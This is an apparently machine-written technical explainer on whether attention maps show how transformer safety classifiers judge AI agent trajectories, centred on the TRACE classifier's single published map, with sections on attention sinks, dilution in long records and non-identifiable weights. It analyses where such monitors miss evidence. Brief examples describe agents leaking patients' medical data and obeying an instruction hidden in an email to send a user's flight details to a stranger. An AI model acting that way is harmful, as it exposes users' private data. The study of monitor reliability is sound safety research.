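# Attention maps as evidence for how a classifier reaches its verdict on an agent's trajectory

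## What an attention map shows and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to do things like search files, send emails and run code, then acting on the results. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the user's first request to the agent's last reply. Some safety classifiers take in a whole trajectory and return a single verdict, safe or unsafe. They are usually transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Inside a transformer, numbers called attention weights determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. An attention map shows those weights, most often as highlighting over the words. Developers publish such maps to argue that a classifier based its verdict on the right parts of the record, or that some internal component works as designed.

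### One verdict for a long record

Before a classifier can process a trajectory, software writes it out as one string, with user requests, tool calls, tool outputs and replies in order, and cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words). *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories averaging 3,950 tokens. Each trajectory is labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, and the unsafe ones are also labelled by source of risk, type of failure and harm, but no label identifies a particular step. *AgentDoG2* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) introduced a successor benchmark, ATBench-Pro, whose trajectories average 49 tool calls and 57,510 tokens, compared with 470 tokens in the older benchmark R-Judge.

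Evidence is easy to miss in a record of that size. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one such classifier, distinguishes sparse, delayed and compositional evidence. Evidence is sparse when a longer harmless text contains at most three telling spans. In one example, a few late lines in a long stretch of ordinary medical guidance reveal a plan to fake a fever. Delayed evidence links an early cue, such as a grant of permission, to a consequence at least four turns later. Evidence is compositional when no span is unsafe by itself. A trajectory discussed elsewhere in the paper fits this last pattern. The user asks the agent to find all patients with Huntington's disease and email their information to a Dr. Martinez. The agent searches the clinical records, looks up the doctor, gets several candidates and sends the list. Searching and emailing are both routine, but the agent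 commits a breach by moving medical data out of the clinical system without checking consent or the recipient.

Labelling conventions differ on whether an unsafe trajectory must contain an unsafe step. *AgentDoG2* calls a trajectory unsafe exactly when at least one of its steps is unsafe, so every unsafe trajectory has a step for the map to highlight, even if an annotator needs the earlier history to recognise it. The compositional cases that Hong and colleagues describe have no such step, and a map with one bright spot would leave out half of the evidence.

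A verdict alone doesn't tell an auditor where in the trajectory the problem lies, and a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the model has located it. In tests reported by *AgentDoG2*, the closed model GPT-6.1-Sol scored 77.5% on ATBench's safe-or-unsafe question (by F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms), but it correctly named the source of the risk in only 38.0% of the unsafe trajectories. Attention maps are therefore appealing, because they seem to show which passage decided the verdict.

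### One attention head in numbers

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector at every position from then on. This running vector is the position's hidden state, and each layer of the network revises it. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it this form:

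Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

An attention head carries out this computation. It multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked row by row, these vectors form the matrices Q, K and V. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query entry by entry with each position's key and adds up the products. The resulting score is high when the query and key match. The head then divides every score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Otherwise scores would tend to grow with dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small for training. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each position's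 value by its weight and sums the results.

In this example, the head is updating the third of three tokens, "forward", "the" and "itinerary". The query for "itinerary" is (1, 1, 0, 2). Each key has four entries, so √dₖ is 2. The keys and values are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
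| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| itinerary | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (0, 2), which is (0.665, 0.850). An attention map of this head would colour "forward" strongly and "the" hardly at all. The map would show only the table's weight column, even though "the" supplied 0.36 of the 0.850 in the second entry, which is one reason weights can mislead.

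### From one head to a verdict

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned matrices, then joined their outputs and multiplied them by another matrix. The layer adds the result to the existing hidden state. A small feed-forward network then updates each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process. After a few layers, the hidden state at "itinerary" contains information from many positions and no longer represents that word alone.

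Attention by itself takes no account of token order, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe the standard remedy, positional encodings, which are position-dependent vectors that the model adds to the token vectors. The lectures also describe the causal mask that most current language models use. Before the softmax, the model sets every score for a later position to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight. In the example, the row for "the" would divide all its weight between "forward" and "the", whatever its query, and the row for "forward" would put a weight of 1 on itself.

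Because of the mask, the hidden state at an early tool call contains nothing about what the agent did afterwards. Only the last position can draw on the entire sequence, so a classifier usually uses it as the readout position, the position whose final hidden state becomes the verdict. In TRACE, Hong and colleagues multiply that hidden state by a learned vector and convert the result into a probability that the trajectory is unsafe. One of the models in *AgentDoG2* instead has a special decision token in its output template and fills that slot in a single pass by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers.

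Some of these sequences also contain latent tokens, which are vectors that occupy places in the sequence like any other token but stand for no word. *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* (2025) introduces them to give the model extra computation through the attention mechanism, and they are not expected to produce readable text. In TRACE, one network condenses the trajectory into 16 latent tokens, and a second network receives the trajectory with those tokens appended at the end. Information about an early tool call can therefore reach the readout position directly from the words of the trajectory or through the latent tokens.

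### Making a map

For a trajectory of 57,510 tokens, one head under a causal mask computes about 1.65 billion attention weights. Highlighted text can show only one number per token, so whoever draws the map has to discard almost all of them and choose which trajectory, layer, head (or average of heads) and query position to show. The query position determines the row, which holds the weights that position gives to all the others. For a classifier, the natural row is the readout position's. The colour scale also affects how the map reads. An even split across 57,510 tokens would give each a weight of about 0.000017, so a bright highlight may stand for a very small share of the attention.

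Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, list the usual operations for visualising attention: selecting a row, selecting a column (the weight that one token receives from every position), summing the columns, averaging the heads and multiplying the matrices of successive layers. They find no accepted standard, and they warn that averaging may dilute the signal because some heads carry little information. In the three-token example, suppose a second head gives "forward", "the" and "itinerary" weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The average of the two heads is then about 0.36, 0.50 and 0.15, so the brightest word on the map changes from "forward" to "the" even though the model is the same.

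Recent papers on safety in driving and robotics make very different choices:

- *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of driving agents, takes the first cross-attention layer, averages over all heads and all queries, and then sums the weights on 280 input tokens into five categories, such as the agent's own vehicle and the other road users.
- *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) relies on one head in a robot controller, head 3 of layer 12.
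- *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) combines all 12 layers of an image model by attention rollout. This method averages the heads in each layer, mixes in an equal part of "each position keeps its own content" to stand for the hidden state that the layer carries over, and multiplies the layers together.

In the robot study, the result also depended on which part of the episode was measured. The study measured how much attention fell on the object relevant to the current phase of the task, and tested how well this separated 44 successful episodes from 36 failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the measure reached 0.70 over the whole episode and 0.89 over the early phase alone. Both figures show only that attention and success were correlated, because the study recorded attention in these trials without altering it. *Seeing Before Colliding* is the most cautious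 of the three about its pictures and offers them "strictly as a qualitative sanity check".

### Token claims and pathway claims

Suppose a classifier flags the Huntington's trajectory as unsafe, and its developer shows an attention map with the patient list and the email call highlighted. The developer might be making a token claim, which is that these tokens drove the verdict. Or they might be making a pathway claim, which is that the verdict depended on information passing through a particular internal route, for instance the latent tokens, which then steered the readout towards the right passages.

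Each claim can be tested by altering the thing it names. If the token claim is right, removing the highlighted tokens, or replacing them with harmless ones, should lower the unsafe probability more than doing the same to an equal number of random tokens. Keeping only the highlighted tokens should preserve most of the verdict. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) works through a small example of this second test. A sentiment model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. The map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With every other word deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words keep (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. They also do better than 46 of 50 random selections of the same size. The comparison with random words is necessary because a model may keep much of its score whichever words remain.

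Testing a pathway claim calls for a different experiment, which keeps the trajectory's text unchanged and alters only the information passed along the pathway. If the verdict depends on this trajectory's latent tokens, replacing them with another trajectory's should make the classifier less accurate.

Either claim can be true without the other. The patient list might drive the verdict while the readout position takes it directly from the words, so replacing the latent tokens would not change the verdict. Or the latent tokens might be necessary because they carry something the map never highlighted, such as the general style of the record. Hong and colleagues also separate the two questions. They write that their experiments on latent tokens do not isolate which trajectory content drives the decision, and they rely on their attention map for that question.

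The map records attention weights from a single unaltered run, but both claims are about what would happen in altered runs. Interventions, deliberate changes of the kind just described, test this directly. However, a text with most of its words missing is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the claim.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

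Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An auditor who looks at the highlighted patient list and agrees that it is the alarming part has established plausibility, because the highlighting matches what a sensible reader would have flagged. This agreement doesn't show whether the classifier used the list.

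A map can help people to judge the model without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model relied on. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement and human-made labels as tests of faithfulness. Step-level labels for ATBench could therefore show whether a map agrees with the annotators, but not whether it is faithful.

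Measurements on language models fit this separation, with limits. Basu and Chakraborty used a dataset of sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the answer. For three models, they measured how much the highlighted words overlapped with the human marks and how well those words held up against random selections in the kind of test described above. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model, so overlap with human marks was not a useful guide to faithfulness in this test. A weak link remains possible, because with about 400 examples per model they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more.

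Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. They use proxies instead, such as deletion tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the model, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers also disagree about what an attention map must do to count as an explanation. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to a paper that denied attention is explanation, argues that the answer depends on how one defines explanation.

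## A single attention map from an agent-safety classifier

Hong and colleagues published one attention map to support their explanation of why TRACE (Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression) works. They propose that the latent tokens from its first network help the second network focus on the risky passages.

### From trajectory to verdict

Both networks start from the same pretrained language model, for example Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The first network, the Compressor, receives the embedded trajectory E (one vector per token) followed by 16 "query tokens", q₁ to q₁₆. These are learned vectors, identical for every trajectory. Despite their name, they are inputs to the network and not the queries that attention heads compute. The latent tokens S are the Compressor's final hidden states at those 16 positions:

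S = Compressor([E; q₁, …, q₁₆]), last 16 positions

The second network, the Reader, receives the trajectory again with the latent tokens after it. A matrix W first converts them to the Reader's embedding space:

Y = [E; W(S)]

The Reader's hidden state at the final position, h_end, then gives the probability that the trajectory is unsafe:

p̂ = σ(wᵀh_end)

Here w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The default threshold for an unsafe verdict is 0.5.

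Training minimises a loss of −ln p̂ on unsafe trajectories and −ln(1 − p̂) on safe ones. An unsafe trajectory scored at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one scored at 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. The error signal passes back through both networks, but training changes few of their parameters. Hong and colleagues update the query tokens, the vector w and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the Compressor's query and value matrices. These total 8.46 million parameters on the 8B models. Hong and colleagues don't list the projection W among the parts they update. The Reader's backbone (everything in it except w) stays frozen.

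The loss depends only on the label for the whole trajectory and does not reward attention to risky passages. If TRACE has learned to attend to them, it has done so as a by-product of learning to get verdicts right.

### Accuracy

Hong and colleagues report results on three benchmarks. ASSEBench has 2,293 agent records covering safety and security risks. Pre-Ex-Bench is synthetic and requires a judgement before the agent acts. R-Judge has 569 records, most of them short. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen3-8B as the backbone. Full fine-tuning retrains all the backbone's weights. AgentAuditor looks up safety guidelines while it judges, and MAGE processes the trajectory step by step and keeps a 512-token written memory.

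| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.17 | 90.49 | 92.39 |
| AgentAuditor | 80.82 | 69.84 | 78.64 |
| MAGE | 83.14 | 90.87 | 92.56 |
| TRACE | 91.57 | 92.06 | 93.40 |

TRACE leads the best baseline by 8.4 points on ASSEBench, but only by 1.2 on Pre-Ex-Bench and 0.8 on R-Judge. MAGE's results on those last two benchmarks vary by more than that between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points on each. R-Judge's test set has about 85 records, so 0.8 points is less than one record. There is also some doubt about where two of the figures, 91.57 and 92.06, come from, because they match to the second decimal those in *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. The design in *DRAFT* is similar, but training also adapted the second network.

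Results on LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, bear more directly on scattered evidence. Hong and colleagues sorted some of its trajectories by type of evidence. TRACE beat MAGE by 8.8 points where the evidence was sparse, 19.4 where it was delayed and 19.9 where it was compositional. In a separate stress test on 200 cases, they lengthened the context from nothing to over 8,000 words, with the most relevant paragraphs first. The safety rate, the benchmark's own score, fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE and from 78% to 55% for MAGE. If these results hold up, TRACE is better than MAGE at combining evidence from distant parts of a record. They don't show how it does so, which the attention map is meant to explain.

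### The published map

The map covers an excerpt from one unsafe trajectory, which Hong and colleagues call representative. They took the readout position's attention weights in the Reader's final layer and laid them over the original words, with stronger highlighting for larger weights. By their description, the highlighting picks out four kinds of passage:

- the user's roleplay framing
- cues in the assistant's reply that signal a permissive style
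- manipulative intent in an intermediate persona
- concrete attack terms in the agent's step

They stress that the attention covers both speakers and several stages of the conversation, and is neither spread diffusely over the excerpt nor confined to the final attack phrase. One would expect this pattern from a classifier that combines evidence across a trajectory.

Next to the map, they call this a qualitative observation. In their introduction, they go further and associate the latent tokens with "attention shifts toward risk-critical segments". Showing a shift would require maps from before and after, and they show only one. In an ablation, an experiment that removes a component, accuracy fell without the latent tokens. They treat this drop as a sign that those tokens are critical for redirecting attention, but the experiment didn't measure attention.

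Hong and colleagues also don't say how they combined the final layer's heads, or how much of the readout's attention went to the latent tokens. The map leaves out these tokens because they aren't among the original words. If the colours were scaled to the brightest word, the map could look the same even if latent tokens received 90% of the attention.

### Generic salience and sequence length

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the map isn't causal evidence and name two other explanations for the highlighting, generic salience and sequence length. The latent tokens might steer attention towards alarming words in general, as a standing instruction to watch for threats would, without carrying anything specific to this trajectory. Alternatively, adding 16 positions might change how the readout divides its attention, whatever those positions contain.

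At first, the second explanation seems too weak to produce a pattern. The extra positions take attention away from the words, but within a single head, if the readout's query stays the same, every word loses the same proportion. The ratio between the weights of two words with scores sᵢ and sⱼ is e to the power of (sᵢ − sⱼ)/√dₖ, which doesn't depend on any other position, so a map scaled to its brightest word would look the same as before.

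This no longer holds once someone averages the heads. In the earlier three-token example, averaging two heads made "the" the brightest word. Now suppose that extra positions take 80% of the second head's attention and none of the first's. The second head's weights on "forward", "the" and "itinerary" drop from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.01, 0.18 and 0.01, and the averages become about 0.34, 0.14 and 0.13. "Forward" is now the brightest word, although the ratios within each head are unchanged. So unless the map shows a single head, the added length alone could have changed the highlighting, whatever the latent tokens contain.

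### What the causal mask permits

In the Reader, every word of the trajectory comes before every latent token, so the causal mask stops the words from attending to the latent tokens in any layer. Because the backbone is also frozen, each word's hidden state, keys and values are exactly what the original language model would compute for the same text without latent tokens. A tool call in turn 9 therefore attends to a permission granted in turn 2 just as it would in the unmodified model, whatever the Compressor has found.

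That leaves the latent positions themselves, plus a separate readout position if there is one. In a trajectory of 3,950 tokens, the average in ATBench, the latent tokens account for 16 of the Reader's 3,966 rows of attention weights, or 0.4%. Those rows matter because the verdict comes from the end of the sequence. Still, the mask narrows what Hong and colleagues can mean when they write that the latent tokens may help to "reweight attention toward risk-critical segments". Only the positions at the end can use the Compressor's findings to link an early permission to its late consequence, because the Reader does not process the trajectory again with those findings available.

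Because the words' keys are fixed, the latent tokens can change the relative brightness of two words within a head only by changing the readout's query. The Compressor could in principle learn to produce vectors that lead to useful readout queries, since training passes error signals through the frozen Reader.

The linking might also happen earlier, in the Compressor. Its 16 query tokens come after the trajectory and can attend to all of it, and the trained adapters can change how the words attend to one another. The published map doesn't cover the Compressor. If the Compressor has merged the permission and its consequence into one latent token, the Reader could base the verdict on that token, and the Reader's attention to the words might have little effect on the verdict.

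### Which position the map belongs to

Hong and colleagues describe the map as showing attention from the "terminal readout". By their equations, this is the last latent token, because the Reader's input ends with the converted latent tokens and h_end is the hidden state at the final position.

On balance, the equations suggest that the readout is the last latent token, though the appendix makes this slightly less certain. There, Hong and colleagues compare two layouts, one ending with the latent tokens and one with a separate decision token after them, and attribute the first to TRACE. But in their proof, they describe the first layout's readout as coming after the latent tokens, which would require a further position that the equation doesn't contain. They prove only that the readout can draw on the whole trajectory and all the latent tokens in both layouts, and don't claim that the layouts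 are otherwise equivalent.

The difference affects how to interpret the map. A decision token would start from the same vector for every trajectory. If it attended more to the risky passages when latent tokens were present, the change would have to come from the latent tokens or from the added length. The last latent token starts from a vector that the Compressor has computed from the trajectory, so it carries the Compressor's output before the Reader's first layer. Its map shows where one part of the condensed record attends, and can't show the latent tokens shifting the attention of a token that starts out the same for every trajectory. Using the last latent token as the readout also complicates experiments on the latent tokens, since a random reordering of all 16 puts a different vector in the readout position 15 times out of 16.

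### Comparison maps

The backbone may attend to roleplay and attack vocabulary even without latent tokens, which would be a simpler explanation than either of the two in the appendix. A map of the same trajectory with the latent tokens removed would test this. If the same four kinds of passage stood out, the latent tokens would not be the reason. However, removing the latent tokens probably removes the readout as well, and reading from the last word instead would change two things at once. Training a version with a separate decision token and keeping that token in both runs would avoid this problem.

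Replacing the latent tokens with 16 random vectors of similar size would test the effect of sequence length. If the highlighting survived, that would suggest the added positions are enough to produce it, while its disappearance would rule them out as the whole cause. Testing generic salience requires latent tokens computed from another unsafe trajectory, because random vectors would remove a general signal for danger along with any specific guidance. If the same passages remained highlighted, a general signal would be the better explanation. Hong and colleagues tried random query tokens in one experiment and another trajectory's latent tokens in another, but they reported only how well the altered classifier performed and did not map its attention.

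Maps of safe trajectories would show whether the highlighting follows actual danger or only alarming words. The most useful trajectories would contain such words in a harmless setting, such as an agent inspecting malware without running it. If attack terms were just as bright in a trajectory that TRACE correctly classified as safe, their brightness could not explain an unsafe verdict.

The misclassified trajectories may be the most informative. TRACE classified the Huntington's trajectory as safe, along with one in which an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email and sent the user's flight details to a stranger. It also wrongly flagged a user's request for an automation that disarms their home security system when their phone joins the Wi-Fi. Hong and colleagues suggest that TRACE treated the patient emails as routine work and that the phrase "disarm security system" triggered the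 false alarm. Attention maps could help check both explanations, but they published none for these cases. If the maps highlighted the patient list and the email call brightly despite the safe verdict, then attention to risky passages would not be enough to produce an unsafe verdict, and the published map would be much weaker evidence of how TRACE reaches its verdicts.

Research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shows that a model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that read text from images of pages, measuring attention from the last input token to the passages containing the answer. When the models answered wrongly, those passages still received clearly more attention than the rest of the page, and almost as much as when the models were right. For one model,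 the researchers then enlarged the relevant passages by half. Of 1,000 answers, 219 changed from wrong to right and 55 from right to wrong, which suggests that many failures came from poor use of evidence the model had already located. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a model that attends to the relevant details in pictures of three-legged animals and still gives the wrong count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also finds that models often attend to the right evidence in their deeper layers without using it in the answer. None of these models is a text classifier, so these findings don't establish whether TRACE has the same problem.

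Maps from other layers would show whether the pattern depends on the choice of the final layer. Zeng and colleagues found that relevant and irrelevant text received about the same attention in roughly the first half of the layers. A gap appeared in the middle layers and lasted to the end, and many heads contributed to it. If TRACE behaves similarly, the final layer is a reasonable place to look, but TRACE may first pick out the evidence in an earlier layer. The readout may already have collected that information before the final layer, because the hidden state carries it forward without further attention. Maps of individual heads would show whether averaging created the pattern.

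A single trajectory, even a representative one, can't show how often the pattern occurs. Researchers need a measure they can compute over many cases. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) divides the attention on the part of an image that a question concerns by the attention on background areas of the same size, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Researchers could do the same for text by comparing annotated risky spans with harmless spans of equal length from the same trajectory. Hong and colleagues' pool of 500 LongSafety trajectories would be suitable, because their annotators had to identify the decisive spans to classify a case as sparse. Researchers would need to report the ratio separately for correct and incorrect verdicts. In the image study, the curves for right and wrong answers overlapped.

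Large samples can also overturn an impression given by individual maps. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused map signals a trustworthy answer. Over 3,090 cases, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate bright areas and −0.012 with how widely attention was spread, neither detectably different from zero. The models did need the regions they attended to, since hiding the most-attended 30% of the image cut accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another.

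## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

The brightest words on an attention map may not have contributed most to the verdict, for several reasons that follow from the mathematics of attention. Some of these reasons apply more strongly to longer records or later layers, and TRACE's map comes from the final layer of a classifier built for long records.

### Weight times value

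A head's output is a sum with one term per position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The weight that position i gives to position j is αᵢⱼ, and f(xⱼ) is position j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. An attention map shows α but not f. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.70 and a transformed value of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a transformed value of length 4. Multiplying each weight by its length gives contributions of length 0.07 and 0.20, so the second token adds almost three times as much with one-fourteenth of the weight.

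Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head, although the standard deviation in an average head was only 22% of the mean. Weight and length were most clearly mismatched for the separator, a marker that ends each passage in BERT's input. Earlier studies had found that the separator attracts a lot of attention, but its weight and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give it the most weight where that value was shortest. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

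Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would correct a map for this effect, using only numbers the model already computes. Hong and colleagues describe no such correction for TRACE.

Length is still an incomplete measure, because it ignores direction. Two long terms that point in opposite directions can cancel out. A single long term may also move the readout's hidden state in a direction that lowers the unsafe probability or has no effect on it. Attention weights are never negative, so a map doesn't show whether a passage made the trajectory look dangerous or safe.

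### Attention sinks

The softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1 even when no position holds anything the head can use. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes little and is usually the first in the sequence.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe an example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the sequence. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is very small unless the previous token is an apostrophe. An attention map of this head would usually show the marker as very bright, even though it adds almost nothing.

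Sinks are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. Hong and colleagues used the 8B model as one of the backbones for TRACE.

Researchers have since worked out much of how sinks form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied several models, including Qwen3-8B, another TRACE backbone. An early layer adds very large values to a few entries of the first token's hidden state. The model rescales this vector before each attention step, and those entries dominate it so much that the first token's key is nearly the same whatever the token is. Heads can learn queries that match this key by default. In Qwen3-8B, 99.93% of the vocabulary produces these large values when placed first. Full stops and newlines can produce them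 elsewhere too, and written-out agent records may contain many newlines.

However, sinks don't depend on spikes. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step, the largest spike fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that older model to other components, including a learned bias in the queries, and concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

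Researchers agree less about what sinks are for. Barbero and colleagues argue that they stop a deep model from blending its tokens together too much. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other hidden states if they had removed the opening marker. Sun and colleagues see sinks as a way to steer some heads towards nearby words. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compare them to a bias term that stores surplus attention without adding to the output. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks appeared.

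Experiments with gates also support the idea that sinks absorb surplus attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a learned gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero, so the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output small. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sun and colleagues also eliminated sinks by gating each head. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect, but their models had only about one million parameters, so their result is weak evidence about models of practical size.

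Some researchers doubt that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured, global information. In a causal model, the first token can't hold information about the rest of the trajectory because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates it. Its vector is the same in every trajectory that starts with that token. A sink further along, such as a newline after a tool output, could carry information about everything before it. Even an empty sink affects the result by taking weight from other positions. If its share rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the other tokens' contributions shrink to an eighth of their size.

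It's unclear how much of this applies to TRACE's final layer. Qwen3-8B starts to cancel its spikes just before the last attention step, whereas Llama 3 8B does so just after it. A final-layer map from a Qwen-based TRACE might therefore have a weaker sink than one from a Llama-based version. Latent tokens could also act as sinks. Even one set to zero would score 0 in the first layer, which is higher than any negative score.

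### Dilution in long records

The more tokens a head has to divide its attention among, the less any one of them gets. Suppose one token's score, after the division by √dₖ, is 5 higher than that of every other token. Its weight among n tokens is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the token's weight is 0.13 among 1,000 tokens and 0.005 among 32,000. The table also includes the average trajectory lengths of R-Judge (470 tokens), ATBench (3,950) and ATBench-Pro (57,510), and the lead the token would need to get half of the head's attention.

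| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 470 | 0.240 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 6.9 |
| 3,950 | 0.036 | 8.3 |
| 32,000 | 0.0046 | 10.4 |
| 57,510 | 0.0026 | 11.0 |

A model can compensate with larger leads, but only up to a point. Barbero and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention cannot stay sharp as the context grows, because a finite vocabulary limits how far apart the scores can be. If the largest possible lead were 8, no token in a 57,510-token trajectory could get a weight above 0.05.

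A map scaled to its brightest word does not show dilution. The token with a lead of 5 looks equally prominent among 1,000 tokens and among 32,000, though its term in the head's output is 28 times smaller in the longer record.

A passage can receive more attention in total than a single token with a much larger weight. Suppose each token in a 100-token passage scores 2 above the background, and one token elsewhere scores 5 above it. After the softmax, the single token has about 20 times the weight of any token in the passage, but the passage as a whole receives about five times as much attention as the single token. This matters for compositional evidence, where a long and unremarkable tool output may supply half of the case. Adding up the weights within each step would reveal such a passage.

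A token's attention weight can also depend on how far back it is. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) averaged attention over all layers and heads in three small language models. A token 80 positions back received 82% to 92% less attention than one 5 positions back. The first token was an exception, and in one Llama model, when it was the token 100 positions back, average attention at that distance was 3.7 times the level at distance 5.

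If TRACE's readout has a similar tendency, it will give an early passage less attention than an equally relevant late one. However, how steeply attention declined did not predict how well the models retrieved facts, and Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without explaining it.

### Different weights with the same output

Two very different attention maps can produce exactly the same head output. Take four tokens with the values (1, 0), (0, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 3). The weights 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 give an output of (0.40, 1.80). So do the weights 0.40, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.02. The fourth token's weight falls from 0.40 to 0.02, yet nothing downstream of the head changes. The outputs match because the fourth value is the average of the second and third, so shifting weight from the fourth token equally to those two leaves the output the same.

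Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that long inputs always offer such freedom. Let a be the row of n weights at one position and V the matrix of n values, each with d entries. The head's output is aV. Adding a change c to the weights leaves the output the same if

cV = 0

and the new weights still add up to 1 if the entries of c add up to 0. The first condition amounts to d equations, one for each entry of the output, and the second adds one more. The change has n unknown entries, so at least n − d − 1 independent directions satisfy all the equations. With 32,000 tokens and 128-dimensional values, that is 32,000 − 128 − 1 = 31,871 directions.

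This number overstates the practical problem, for two reasons. The first is that weights cannot be negative. Brunner and colleagues show that the weights can still change without changing the head's output, because the softmax makes every weight positive and a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. But a weight of 0.00003 can fall by no more than 0.00003. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, it can move that weight elsewhere without changing its output only if a weighted average of the other tokens' values is close to that token's value.

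The other reason is that a model computes its weights from queries and keys, so they can't take arbitrary values. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts alternative weights only if the head's computation could produce them. With the keys fixed, only the query can vary. A 128-entry query gives 128 unknowns, and keeping a 128-entry output the same imposes 128 equations, so an alternative may not exist.

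This second limit matters especially for TRACE, whose latent tokens can rearrange a head's attention among the words only through the readout's query. The 31,871 directions show that nobody could work out the map from the head's output, but they don't show that TRACE could have produced a different map and reached the same verdict. In 2019 and 2020, researchers ran experiments on text classifiers to look for such counterfactual weights.

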